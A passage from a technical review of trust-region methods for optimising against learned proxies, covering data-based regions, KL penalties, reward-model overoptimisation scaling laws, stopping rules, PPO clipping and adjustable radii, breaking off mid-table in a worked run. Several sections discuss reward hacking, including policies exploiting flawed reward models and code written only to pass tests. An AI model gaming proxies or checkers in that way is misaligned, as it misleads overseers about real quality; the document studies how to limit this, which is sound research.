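The hull raised the average solving time for the boosted trees from half a second to a minute. Splitting the data into 50 clusters and solving for each in parallel cut that time by 89%, and the best basket cost less than 0.25% more on average. When the hull was enlarged in a simplified version of the problem, the true palatability stayed near the required 0.5 for margins below about 0.25. The model was still usable a little way outside the data, but nobody could have known how far without the formula for true palatability.

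In their other case, the hull enforces rules that nobody has written down. They searched for chemotherapy regimens using the records of earlier clinical trials, with a yes-or-no variable for each of 28 drugs. A mixture of past regimens gives a clear yes or no for every drug only if all the regimens in it used the same drugs. The hull therefore limits the program to drug combinations that some trial has tested, and forces the dose of any unused drug to zero. The resulting regimens had an estimated survival of 12.1 months, compared with 10.9 for the treatments given in the trials. Both figures come from other learned models, so they are not evidence that patients would live longer.

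### Following the density of the data

Neither a box nor a single hull reflects where the data are dense or sparse. Shi and colleagues compared the hull with several regions based on outlier-detection methods.

The *Mahalanobis distance* counts standard deviations from the mean while allowing for correlations. With μ for the mean of the past designs and C for their covariance matrix, it is

√[(x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)]

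The factory's average mould is 5 cm by 2.5 mm. The real nail of 8 cm by 4 mm and the flimsy one of 8 cm by 1 mm are equally far from that average in ordinary distance. Their Mahalanobis distances are 1.41 and 4.24, because longer moulds in the data tend to be thicker and the flimsy nail is long but thin. A common cut-off for two normally distributed variables is 2.45, which would include the real nail and exclude the flimsy one. The resulting region is an ellipse, which suits data that form a single rounded cloud.

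A *one-class support vector machine* (SVM) adds up a bell-shaped contribution from each of a number of selected past designs and requires the total to exceed a threshold:

Σ αⱼ exp(−γ‖xⱼ − x‖²) ≥ ρ

The weights αⱼ and the threshold ρ come from fitting the method to the data, while the user chooses γ, which determines how quickly each contribution fades with distance. The nearest-neighbour region limits a design's average distance to the K closest past designs. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the data vary most, and the region based on it limits how far a design can be from the flat surface that those directions span.

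An *isolation forest* consists of many trees, each of which splits the data at random values of randomly chosen variables. Fewer cuts are needed to isolate a design that is far from the others than one with many close neighbours. Shi and colleagues accept a design only if the compartment it falls into, called a leaf, is more than d cuts deep in every tree. They set d to 5 or 6, about half the average depth of the data. In the optimisation problem, a 0-or-1 variable for each leaf records whether it is chosen. The constraints require exactly one chosen leaf per tree, exclude leaves that are too shallow, and keep the design within the limits of every chosen leaf. Each leaf is a box, so the region is a union of boxes where the data are dense.

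They tested all of these on seven standard mathematical functions with two to ten variables, where the aim was to find the minimum. For each function they drew ten sets of 1,000 points and added noise that varied as much as the function itself. They then fitted a linear regression, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a neural network to each set, which gave 210 problems. The baseline restricted the search only to the range of the data, which is in effect a box. The table shows how much of the gap between the baseline's result and the true optimum each region closed, and how much it reduced the prediction error at the chosen design, both on average.

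| Region | Gap to the optimum closed | Prediction error removed |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 73.0% | 81.6% |
| One-class SVM, faster algorithm | 64.3% | 75.1% |
| One-class SVM, general solver | 62.1% | 75.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.2% | 62.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 46.2% | 52.4% |
| Convex hull | 43.9% | 49.9% |
| Principal components | 21.3% | 23.3% |

The isolation forest gave a better result than the box in 194 of the 210 problems and a worse one in 15. On a four-variable function, most problems took less than two seconds to solve with the isolation forest or any other region except the SVM. With the linear regression, the general solver needed nearly its full hour on all ten SVM problems and proved only two of its answers optimal.

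The best design already on record is a more demanding baseline, and finding it takes no optimisation. With a neural network as the proxy, the average result beat that design on one of the seven functions under box limits, two under the hull and five under the isolation forest. On the five functions where the hull's average result fell short, the search moved to designs with better predicted values than the best past design but, on average, worse true ones. This is reward hacking inside the region if the best past design is the reference point.

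The test also favours regions that stay close to the densest data, because Shi and colleagues centred each cloud of points on the true optimum. They repeated the experiment after removing the points closest to the optimum, and the isolation forest still gave the best result in 14 of 21 combinations of function and model. But this left a hole in the middle of the cloud, so staying close to the centre was still the right strategy. We can't tell from either experiment how these regions compare when the best design is at the edge of the data or beyond it.

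### Including the measured scores

The regions above depend only on where the past designs were and not on how well they did. Zhu and Burer (2025), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, build the hull from designs and scores together. If yᵢ is the measured score of design xᵢ and g is the proxy, they require

(x, g(x)) = λ₁(x₁, y₁) + … + λ_N(x_N, y_N)

with the usual conditions on the weights. The new design must be a mixture of past designs, and its predicted score must be the same mixture of their measured scores. It follows that the predicted score can never exceed the best score on record. The true score still can.

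One of their examples, restated as a maximisation problem, has the true objective −(x − 1.75)², which peaks at x = 1.75 with a value of 0. A line fitted to exact measurements at x = 1, 1.75, 2.25 and 3 slopes downwards. With an ordinary hull, the optimiser chooses x = 1, where the line predicts −0.09 but the true value is −0.56. Because x = 1 is one of the measured points, the data already contradict this prediction. The extended hull excludes x = 1 because reaching it would require putting all the weight on that measurement. The optimiser then stops at x = 1.375, where the prediction is −0.28 and the true value is −0.14.

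Zhu and Burer ran 37,800 experiments on the same seven functions, with less noise than in the earlier comparison and with data either centred on the optimum or spread evenly over the whole range. The extended hull had the lowest median prediction error on all seven functions when the data were centred on the optimum, and on six when they were evenly spread. The isolation forest did less well here. With evenly spread data, its median prediction error was larger than the box's on two functions, although it came closer than the extended hull to the true optimum on four. A region can improve predictions without leading to a better design, and vice versa. In a small pricing problem, the extended hull cut the prediction error to 16% of the box's, but its error in the optimal revenue was almost eleven times the box's.

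They also set avocado prices for eight regions of the United States, using a demand model fitted to sales from 2015 to 2022. With no limit except a maximum price of $2, the program set the price at exactly $2 in seven regions, although the average recorded price was $1.14, and predicted a weekly profit of $45.84 million. Adding a trust region lowered the prediction to $39.51 million with a box, $38.02 million with a hull and $32.54 million with an extended hull. Average revenue in an off-peak week had been $31.10 million. Nobody tried the prices, so nobody knows which prediction is closest to the truth. But $13 million of predicted profit depended on how the analyst drew the trust region, so it makes sense to solve such a problem under several trust regions before acting on any one answer.

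### Small regions around tested designs

You can also draw a separate region around each of several promising designs. *Optimizing Sensor Placement for Hydrogen Leak Detection in Enclosed Infrastructure* (Wang, Tan Jerome and colleagues, 2026) used this method to place 15 sensors under the ceiling of a 50 by 30 metre underground car park. The true objective was a score based on 180 simulated leaks, which rewarded detection, speed and floor coverage and penalised breaches of the placement rules. A genetic algorithm, which breeds new layouts from the best earlier ones, had already evaluated thousands of layouts. A neural network learned to predict the score from 800 of these, and a second optimiser then searched for the layout with the highest predicted score.

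Without a trust region, the simulator's score for the chosen layout was 0.11 below the network's prediction. The researchers then subtracted a penalty for moving more than a radius r from the starting layout x₀:

λ max(0, ‖x − x₀‖² − r²)

The radius was 5 metres. The weight λ is 0.05 in the main text but 0.5 in the supplement. In the final run the gap was +0.017, so the simulator's score was slightly above the prediction.

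However, that run also differed from the early ones because the researchers had added a bonus for covering blind spots, changed how the program handled walls, and started five of the twenty searches from random layouts instead of good ones. The main text attributes the smaller gap to these measures together, while the supplement attributes it to the trust region. The other changes do not obviously correct a network that overestimates, so the trust region probably accounts for much of the improvement, but no reported run tests it alone.

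The predictions improved more than the design did. The final layout scored 0.8165 in the simulator, compared with 0.826 for the genetic algorithm's best layout. Wang and colleagues point out that their method used 800 simulator evaluations and the genetic algorithm used 11,307, but the 800 layouts came from the genetic algorithm's history. The method therefore saves evaluations only for someone who already has such a history or can reuse the network.

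### A learned critic with adjustable strength

*Offline model-based optimisation* is a search that uses only a fixed set of past results, with no new measurements along the way. In *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024) draw the region for such problems with a second neural network, a critic c, trained to give high values to past designs and low values to the optimiser's candidates. A limit on how quickly the critic's output may change with the design prevents it from separating the two groups by an arbitrary amount. Under that limit, the largest possible difference between the two groups' average values is proportional to the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance one would have to move the candidates to turn them into the past designs.

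A candidate x is inside the region if

(average of c over the past designs) − c(x) ≤ 0

so it must look at least as typical as the average past design. This is quite strict. Unless the critic gives every past design the same value, some of them fall outside the region themselves.

This constraint is difficult to impose directly, so Yao and colleagues multiply its left-hand side by a weight λ and subtract the result from the proxy. λ does the same job as τ in language model training, but the method adjusts it during the search. It writes λ as α/(1 − α) and compares 200 values of α between 0 and 1. For each value, it estimates an upper limit on the predicted score of any design that satisfies the constraint, then keeps the value with the lowest limit. The estimate relies on random samples, so the constraint holds only approximately. The method also retrains the critic periodically on the latest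 candidates, which makes it harder for the optimiser to keep exploiting a weakness in an earlier critic.

Yao and colleagues combined this with Bayesian optimisation, a search method that needs relatively few evaluations, and compared the resulting method with earlier ones on tasks from several scientific fields. When each method could propose only one design, theirs had an average rank of 3.8 and the runner-up 5.5. With 128 designs each, the average ranks were 3.0 and 4.6. That is a clear lead, but an average rank of 3.8 means that other methods often did better on individual tasks, and ranks do not show how large the differences were.

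### Many variables, thin surfaces and distant optima

All of these regions become harder to use as the number of variables grows. Suppose there are n variables, each running from −1 to 1, and one past design at each end of every axis, with the other variables at zero. The box around these designs is the whole cube. Their hull fills only 1/n! of it, which is a half for two variables, a sixth for three and less than one part in three million for ten. More data can enlarge the hull, but not quickly enough. Zhu and Burer cite an argument by Balestriero and colleagues that a new sample, even from the same source, almost never falls inside the hull of the existing ones when there are about 100 variables or more.

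In such problems, lying outside the hull is no longer a warning sign, because nearly all good designs lie there. A model that predicts well on ordinary test data must already be extrapolating beyond the hull. Enlarging the hull is one remedy, but the user then has to choose ε. Using an isolation forest instead does not avoid the difficulty, because the problem also takes longer to solve. Zhu and Burer left it out of their 20-variable test because a single run could take more than half an hour.

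Data with many variables often lie close to a thin surface, because the variables depend on one another. If the surface is curved, the convex hull of the data also includes the space that the curve encloses. For example, if the past designs form a ring of radius 1, the centre of the ring is in their hull, although it is a distance of 1 from every design. Similarly, the pixel-by-pixel average of two portraits is in their hull but looks like a double exposure, not a face. A search can therefore leave the surface while every variable keeps an ordinary value, a failure known as manifold drift.

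The region then has to follow the surface. Principal components do this if the surface is nearly flat, but they limit only the distance from the surface, not the position along it. That may be one reason they did so badly in the comparison by Shi and colleagues, who removed just one direction and left the program free to move in all the others. For curved surfaces, Yao and colleagues use an autoencoder, a pair of networks that translates designs such as molecules into a short list of coordinates and back. The optimiser and the critic work with those coordinates, so a small move usually leads to another plausible molecule. But the autoencoder is also learned from past designs and, like the proxy, may fail far from them.

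Even a well-drawn region contains only designs that the data support to some degree. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their hull would exclude a much cleaner engine if it differed greatly from the recorded ones. In the car park, Wang and colleagues found that sensors could not cover corners more than 5 metres from any position in the starting layouts, however large the bonus. A wider region would let the optimiser reach such designs, but the data don't show whether they are good. Yang and colleagues suggest alternating between optimisation and fresh runs of the full simulation, so that the network's data and the hull grow with each result. This is much like collecting new labels for a reward model.

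## Setting the size of the region and making the limit hold

Besides a centre and a shape, a trust region needs a size, which for a policy is a limit on its divergence from the reference policy. Most people who train language models never set this limit directly, but instead set the penalty weight τ and accept whatever divergence results. Those who do set a limit also need to make sure that training stays within it, which the most common algorithm does not guarantee.

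### How a penalty weight becomes a radius

Suppose we want the highest expected proxy score among all policies whose KL divergence from π₀ is at most κ. The usual method puts a price τ on divergence, known as a Lagrange multiplier, and maximises

E_π[r] − τ (KL(π‖π₀) − κ)

Since τκ is a constant, this is the same penalised objective as in language-model training. For each radius that restricts the optimiser, some penalty coefficient puts the best policy exactly on the boundary. That coefficient is also the amount of proxy score the optimiser would gain from one more nat of KL divergence (a nat is the unit under natural logarithms).

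The exact solution used earlier, the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/τ), takes only one step to derive. Let

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/τ)

Taking the logarithm of π* and substituting gives

E_π[r] − τ KL(π‖π₀) = τ log Z − τ KL(π‖π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the best policy. Its distance from the reference is

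KL(π*‖π₀) = E_π*[r]/τ − log Z ≈ Var(r)/(2τ²)

where Var(r) is the variance of the proxy score under the reference policy and the approximation holds for small moves. Halving the weight therefore roughly quadruples the divergence. The proxy's gain is about Var(r)/τ, which is proportional to the square root of the divergence, so researchers often plot results against d = √KL.

In the example, the ordinary output has probability 0.9, and the odd one has probability 0.1 and scores one point higher. A weight of 1 then gives a radius of 0.07 nats, a weight of 0.5 gives 0.41 nats, and a weight of 0.25 gives 1.58 nats.

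The correspondence holds only for a given proxy. If retraining the reward model doubles its scores, the same weight of 1 allows 0.41 nats. Worse, if the reward model mistakenly scores the odd output ten points higher, that output's probability rises to 99.96% under a weight of 1. A hard limit of 0.07 nats would hold it at about 23%, however large the error. A fixed penalty weight lets the policy move furthest when the proxy is most wrong, which is a good reason to fix the radius and let the weight adjust.

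### Where the true score peaks

Finding the best radius requires measuring the true objective, which is usually expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by using a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. Finally, they optimised GPT-3 policies against the smaller models and tracked how the large model scored the policies' answers.

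They optimised in two ways. *Best-of-n sampling* draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning, here with PPO, changes the policy itself. If R is the gain in true score over the reference policy, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, α measures how much true score the first moves bring, and β how quickly the proxy's errors overtake it.

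The gain peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so the best distance is d = α/(2β) and the gain there is α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at d = α/β, twice the best distance. For reinforcement learning, α − β log d − β = 0, so the best distance is d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at e ≈ 2.7 times that distance. Beyond these zero-gain distances, the policy is worse than the reference, which is reward hacking as defined here.

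For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, or 4 nats. The divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, which passes 4 nats at n = 148. The gain falls to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples. At n = 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, the gain on this curve would still be about two-thirds of its peak.

Such a curve can also guide the choice of radius. Dividing the best-of-n formula by d gives a straight line, α − βd, so two measurements determine it. With these coefficients, people rating answers at n = 6 and n = 25 would find gains of about 0.74 and 0.94, enough to place the peak near n = 148 without collecting ratings there. Real ratings are noisy, so more measurements would be wise. This kind of extrapolation has worked at least once, when Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n =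 1,000 and found that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

A better proxy justifies a larger region. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and cutting β by a fifth in the example moves the peak from 4 nats to 6.25. The effect can be stronger in reinforcement learning because the peak depends exponentially on α/β. If α is twice β, the peak is at 7.4 nats, and the same cut moves it to 20 nats. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

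A radius chosen for one optimisation method does not carry over to another. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same improvement, and also to reach the same deterioration. Some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting the proxy or true score, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour greatly within a tight limit. Policy size mattered less, as policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak true score at almost the same divergence.

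The reinforcement-learning curve also gives an estimate of what fresh labels are worth. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k and each starts with a new reward model of the same quality, the gains add up to

R = d (α − β log d + β log k)

so the extra rounds add βd log k. The best total distance is k times as long, which means that the best distance within each round stays the same. The calculation assumes that distances add up across rounds and that α and β do not change, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail for very short rounds.

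These experiments are from 2022, and a model supplied the "true" score, so they leave out any mistakes that human judges would make. Gao and colleagues also warn that the curves may break down once policies are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's judgements as the true score, found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO-like training, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for answer length during training did not eliminate the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

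### A penalty as a way of stopping early

Gao and colleagues found that a penalty can limit how far the policy moves but does not produce a better policy at the same distance. When they varied the penalty weight, the true score depended only on the distance moved. Training with a penalty settled at a shorter distance, which had the same effect on the true score as stopping an unpenalised run there. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the true score, so it widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement-learning runs.

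They add that the result may be sensitive to the training settings. Lambert disagrees with the result in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on training from human feedback, where he writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance, although training may take longer to reach that distance. He offers no experiment to support this. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that policies at the same distance can differ in quality, but they compared different centres, not different penalty weights around the same centre.

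Even if a penalty only stops training early, it is useful when nobody is measuring the true score during the run. But it doesn't make it safe to optimize a bad proxy further, and its weight still has to be set correctly.

### Stopping when the proxy's gain slows

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a stopping rule that doesn't require measuring the true reward during training. The rule uses a policy's *occupancy measure* η, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Expected return is linear in η. The possible occupancy measures form a convex shape with flat faces, and the proxy and the true reward are two directions within it, with an angle θ between them.

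An optimiser that follows the proxy first moves in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward as long as θ is below 90 degrees. When the optimiser reaches a face, it has to turn and slide along that face. Each turn takes it farther from the proxy's direction, and the true reward may start to fall after any of them.

If a step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, the proxy's gain per unit of distance is cos φ times its greatest possible value. Some true reward within θ of the proxy falls as soon as φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently when cos φ < sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop before the first step for which

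(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved in η) < sin θ × (greatest possible gain per unit distance)

With θ = 30 degrees, training stops when the proxy is rising at less than half its greatest rate.

The nail factory has the same geometry, with a curved boundary instead of flat faces. Its proxy is a and its true value is a + b, which are 45 degrees apart, so the threshold is 0.71. The first step of 0.1 from the best mould raises the proxy by 0.068, a rate of 0.68. This is below the threshold, so the rule rejects the step and the factory stays at its best mould.

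However, whoever applies the rule must supply an upper bound on θ. If the factory had assumed 30 degrees, it would have continued to about a = 1.22 and b = 0.71, where the value has dropped from 2 to 1.93. If the bound is too small, the loss can be as bad as with no rule at all. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from an expensive direct evaluation such as expert judgement. The occupancy measure is also hard to estimate in large problems.

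In tests on small grids, trees and random environments, using pairs of rewards with a known angle between them, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments without the rule and in none with it. But stopping early gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment. This is because the rule guards against every true reward within θ of the proxy, while the actual one would usually have kept rising. The losses were smaller when θ was small, so the rule is most useful when the proxy is already quite good.

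### When no weight selects the desired policy

A single penalty weight λ has to be large enough to rule out hacking and small enough to permit improvement, and these demands can conflict. To check how often they do, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, trained three policies in each of four small gridworlds. The *frozen* policy learned in a safe version of the environment and served as the reference. The *hacking* policy learned from the flawed reward, and the *oracle* from the true one. They then tested whether any λ would rank the oracle above the other two on the penalised proxy.

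Let J be a policy's proxy return and D its divergence from the frozen policy, with subscripts F, O and H for frozen, oracle and hacking. If the hacking policy is farther from the reference than the oracle, λ must satisfy

(J_H − J_O)/(D_H − D_O) < λ < (J_O − J_F)/D_O

Suppose the proxy returns are 10 for the frozen policy, 14 for the oracle and 30 for the hacking policy, and the oracle and hacking policies are at distances 2 and 3. The weight would have to be above 16 for the oracle to beat the hacking policy, and below 2 for it to beat the frozen policy. With these returns, a weight could meet both conditions only if the hacking policy were at a distance of more than 10, which is five times the oracle's distance. If the hacking policy has a higher proxy return than the oracle and is closer, no weight works.

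The table shows the percentage of ten training runs in which a suitable weight existed. The researchers measured the distance between occupancy measures with either KL or the square root of chi-squared. They turned the learned action values into policies in two ways. The soft policy gives better actions higher probability, while the greedy policy takes the best action but has a 5% chance of taking a random one instead.

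| Policy and distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Greedy, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In nine of the sixteen combinations, no run had a suitable weight. In Rocks and Diamonds, for example, a switch makes worthless rocks appear ten times as valuable as diamonds, and no weight ranked the oracle first. Even where suitable weights exist, they may differ from run to run, and finding one requires the oracle's return, which nobody has in practice.

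The test compares only three policies, and the policy that maximises the penalised proxy could be a fourth one that is better than the frozen policy and doesn't hack. Opryshko and colleagues are also arguing for their own method, which screens each new experience before the system learns from it and needs some initial hack-free data. But the inequality holds in general. A penalty works only if hacking takes the policy much farther from the reference than honest improvement does.

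### A radius that follows from the data

A common way to improve a policy is to sample answers, keep those that succeed and train the model to imitate them. This involves no explicit radius or penalty, but Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that it is a trust-region method, with a chi-squared limit whose radius follows from the data.

The case of a single choice shows why. Let Q(y) be the probability that option y succeeds and V the reference policy's average success rate. By Bayes' rule, the successful samples follow the distribution

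π₊(y) = π₀(y) Q(y)/V

so the probability ratio is Q(y)/V, and the chi-squared divergence, which is the variance of that ratio, equals Var(Q)/V². The new success rate is E[Q²]/V, which exceeds V by Var(Q)/V. As a fraction of V, the improvement is therefore also Var(Q)/V², exactly the distance moved. No other policy at the same chi-squared distance can do better, because the gain is the covariance of the ratio with Q, and that is largest when the two are proportional. The exponential solution under a KL penalty also reweights the reference policy, but there the user chooses τ. Here there is nothing to choose.

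Conditioning on success barely changes the policy when the options have similar success rates. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the reference policy picks each half the time. Conditioning on success raises the overall success rate from 50% to only 50.005%. Russo regards this as a safe kind of failure, because the lack of change is easy to notice and the policy cannot have got much worse.

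The radius can also be very large. If an automatic checker either passes or fails each complete answer, exact conditioning keeps only the passing answers and multiplies their probability by 1/V, where V is the pass rate. With a pass rate of 1%, the factor is 100 and the chi-squared divergence is 99. If one answer in a thousand tricked the checker before conditioning, one in ten will do so afterwards. The method raises the probability of these answers by the same factor as that of honest answers that pass.

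Russo's guarantee that performance cannot fall assumes that success means what we want it to mean. For a proxy criterion, he shows that the expected true gain from changing the choice in one state, relative to the gain from conditioning on true success, is

√(I_proxy/I_true) × correlation

where I is Var(Q)/V² under each criterion and the correlation is between the options' true and proxy advantages. A proxy that separates the options more sharply can thus beat the true criterion, but if the correlation is negative, performance falls.

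He illustrates both effects with 100 options that give rewards between 0 and 1. One reliably gives about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but often give close to 0 or 1. Counting only rewards above a fairly high threshold as successes favours the reliable option and works better than using the true average. If the threshold is too high, the volatile options exceed it more often than the reliable one and performance gets worse. The chi-squared distance is easy to compute from the two policies without new samples, but when the reward is a proxy, it measures improvement on the proxy.

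The theorem also describes an exact update, which a trained network only approximates. For text generation, the network's success rate can differ from the exact update's by up to √(Δ/2), where Δ is the excess training loss. An excess of 0.02 could therefore lower the success rate by up to ten percentage points.

### Why clipping does not bound the distance

All of this assumes that the policy stays within its limit. PPO is supposed to keep each new policy close to the previous one by *clipping*. Let ρ be the ratio of the new to the old probability of a sampled action, and A the action's estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

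min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. With ε = 0.2 and a good action, the objective rises until the ratio reaches 1.2 and is flat beyond that point. The optimiser then has no reason to raise the ratio further, but nothing pulls it back either. A single large step can carry the ratio well past 1.2. All actions also share the same network, so updates for other samples can keep pushing it after its own term has gone flat. As Zentner, Huang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Guaranteed Trust Region Optimization via Two-Phase KL Penalization*, an individual update can be of any size.

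The probability ratio of one sampled token is also a poor measure of distance. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.0012, the ratio is 1.2 and the distribution has hardly changed. If it rises from 0.8 to 0.96, the KL divergence is almost 6,000 times larger, but clipping treats the two changes alike because the ratio is again 1.2. For language models, Qi and colleagues propose limiting an estimate of the distance between whole next-token distributions instead of the ratio.

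### Enforcing the limit

Zentner and colleagues enforce the limit with a penalty whose weight adjusts during training. Their method, FixPO, measures the largest KL divergence between the new and old policies over the states in each batch. The weight goes up if that divergence exceeds a third of the limit and goes down otherwise, which leaves a margin for error. After each pass through the data, a *fixup phase* checks every sampled state. If any state is over the limit, the method takes steps that only reduce the divergence, and repeats this until every state is within the limit.

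The fixup phase usually needed 5 to 10 extra steps after about 160 ordinary ones. Without the margin, it needed more than 100, and rewards were lower. A constant weight of 10 also worked fairly well, but some runs then needed many corrections and lost reward. The guarantee covers only the states in the sample, and Zentner and colleagues can't prove that the fixup phase always ends, although it did in practice.

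Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, enforce a limit on every token that a language model produces. Whenever the new next-token distribution is too far from the old one, they replace it with the closest distribution inside the limit. This projection has the form

π ∝ π_old^(η/(1+η)) × π_new^(1/(1+η))

where η is again a Lagrange multiplier, which a quick one-dimensional search finds separately for each token. Suppose the old probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the new ones are 0.5 each, and the limit is 0.092 nats. Then η = 1 and the projected probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. Unlike clipping, the projection still passes on a learning signal from tokens at the limit. A vocabulary can have over 150,000 tokens, but the 5 to 10 most likely ones usually hold more than 99.99% of the probability, so the method works with those few.

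The projected distribution always respects the limit, but it exists only during training. The model people use afterwards is the unprojected one, which could in principle be any distance outside the limit. An extra term in the objective pulls it towards the projection, so it should end up close, but this isn't guaranteed.

A limit per token also allows a lot of movement over a long answer, because the divergence of the whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences of its tokens. With a limit of 0.01 nats per token, the divergence of a 1,000-token answer could reach 10 nats in one update, well past the peak at 4 nats in the best-of-n example. Most tokens stay far below their limit, so the actual divergence is much smaller, but anyone auditing such a run should measure the divergence of complete answers from a fixed reference.

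### Stability and true reward

FixPO and TROLL both made training more stable. FixPO avoided large drops in reward on six simulated control tasks and did better than the other methods on three of them. On a set of 50 robot-arm tasks, with 150 runs per method, it performed about as well as PPO and another trust-region method. PPO needed very large batches to stay stable there, while FixPO worked without any change of settings. However, on most tasks a version without the fixup phase earned more reward than FixPO, though some of its runs went badly because the limit did not hold.

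TROLL produced larger gains, improving success rates over clipping by about 3 to 10 percentage points in mathematics and 7 to 18 in programming. Some models trained stably with TROLL when clipping failed completely. Becker and colleagues found improvements with several ways of estimating advantages, so the gains do not depend on one algorithm.

None of these experiments tested for reward hacking. The control tasks define their own reward, and the mathematics and programming tasks use automatic checks of the results, so the proxy is close to the true objective. A better optimiser earns more true reward there, but with a flawed reward model it could reach the point of over-optimisation sooner. Both methods also limit only the size of each step, so the policy can still drift over many updates.

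### Training without a reference penalty

TROLL has no penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, and leaving this penalty out has become common in training for reasoning. DAPO and Dr. GRPO, two well-known recipes from 2025, both drop the penalty for moving away from the starting model. DAPO argues that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning, so holding it back serves no purpose. Dr. GRPO argues that a rule that checks the final answer stays reliable on unfamiliar outputs, unlike a learned reward model. Dropping the penalty also removes the need to run a second copy of the model during training.

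These are good arguments when the checker tests everything that matters. For a mathematics problem, a correct final number is usually all one wants. But a program that passes its tests may still be wrong, or may have been written only to satisfy those tests. The checker is then a proxy like any other, and a recipe without a reference penalty has no anchored region to limit how far the policy exploits it.

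## Testing each step against the true objective and adjusting the radius

Anyone who fixes a radius in advance has to guess where the proxy stops being reliable. If someone can measure the true objective at each trial point, the ratio test can correct that guess during the search. Under certain conditions, the search is then guaranteed to approach a stationary point of the true objective, not just of the proxy.

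### The algorithm and its constants

Bunin (2014) sets out the standard algorithm in *On the Equivalence Between the Modifier-Adaptation and Trust-Region Frameworks*. The user chooses a starting point x₀, an initial radius Δ₀, thresholds 0 < η₁ ≤ η₂ < 1 and shrinking factors 0 < γ₁ ≤ γ₂ < 1, and measures f(x₀). For a maximisation problem, round k then goes as follows.

1. Build a proxy g_k that approximates f within a distance Δ_k of the current centre x_k.
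2. Find a trial point within that distance that raises g_k by a sufficient amount.
3. Measure f at the trial point and compute the ratio ρ_k = [f(trial) − f(x_k)] / [g_k(trial) − g_k(x_k)].
4. If ρ_k ≥ η₁, accept the trial point as the new centre. Otherwise keep the old centre.
5. If ρ_k ≥ η₂, keep the radius or enlarge it. If ρ_k is between η₁ and η₂, multiply the radius by a factor between γ₂ and 1. If ρ_k < η₁, multiply it by a factor between γ₁ and γ₂.

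*Trust-Region Approximation of Extreme Trajectories in Power System Dynamics* (Maldonado, Constantinescu and colleagues, 2021) gives 1/4 and 3/4 as the usual thresholds. With these values, the optimiser accepts a step if the real gain is at least a quarter of the predicted gain, and enlarges the region only if it is at least three quarters. Typically, the radius is also halved after a failure and doubled after a clear success. Rieussec and Bastin mention a sensitivity analysis by Gould and colleagues that instead recommends thresholds of η₁ = 0.0001 and η₂ = 0.99, a shrinking factor of 0.25 and an expansion factor of 3.5. An optimiser with these settings accepts almost any real gain but enlarges the region only after achieving at least 99% of the predicted gain.

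If f is measured exactly, every accepted step raises it, because both η₁ and the predicted gain are positive. The value of f at the centre therefore never falls below its starting value, which rules out reward hacking at the final point however bad the proxy is.

Setting η₁ to zero would still prevent steps that make the true objective worse, but the optimiser could accept steps with ever smaller gains and never settle at a stationary point. Rieussec and Bastin cite a one-variable example by Yuan in which such a search cycles among three points, two of which are not stationary.

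### A worked run

Take the earlier objective f(x) = 4x − x², with a feasible set from 0 to 3 and a search range from 0 to 6. This time the proxy is exact on the feasible set and too high outside it:

g(x) = f(x) for x ≤ 3, and g(x) = f(x) + 3(x − 3)² for x > 3

Over the whole range, g is highest at x = 6, where g = 15 and f = −12. The optimiser starts at x = 1 with a radius of 5, halves the radius after each rejection and doubles it after each success. Suppose that measurements outside the feasible set still return the formula's value for f.

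| Centre | Radius | Trial point | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 12 | −15 | −1.25 | Rejected |
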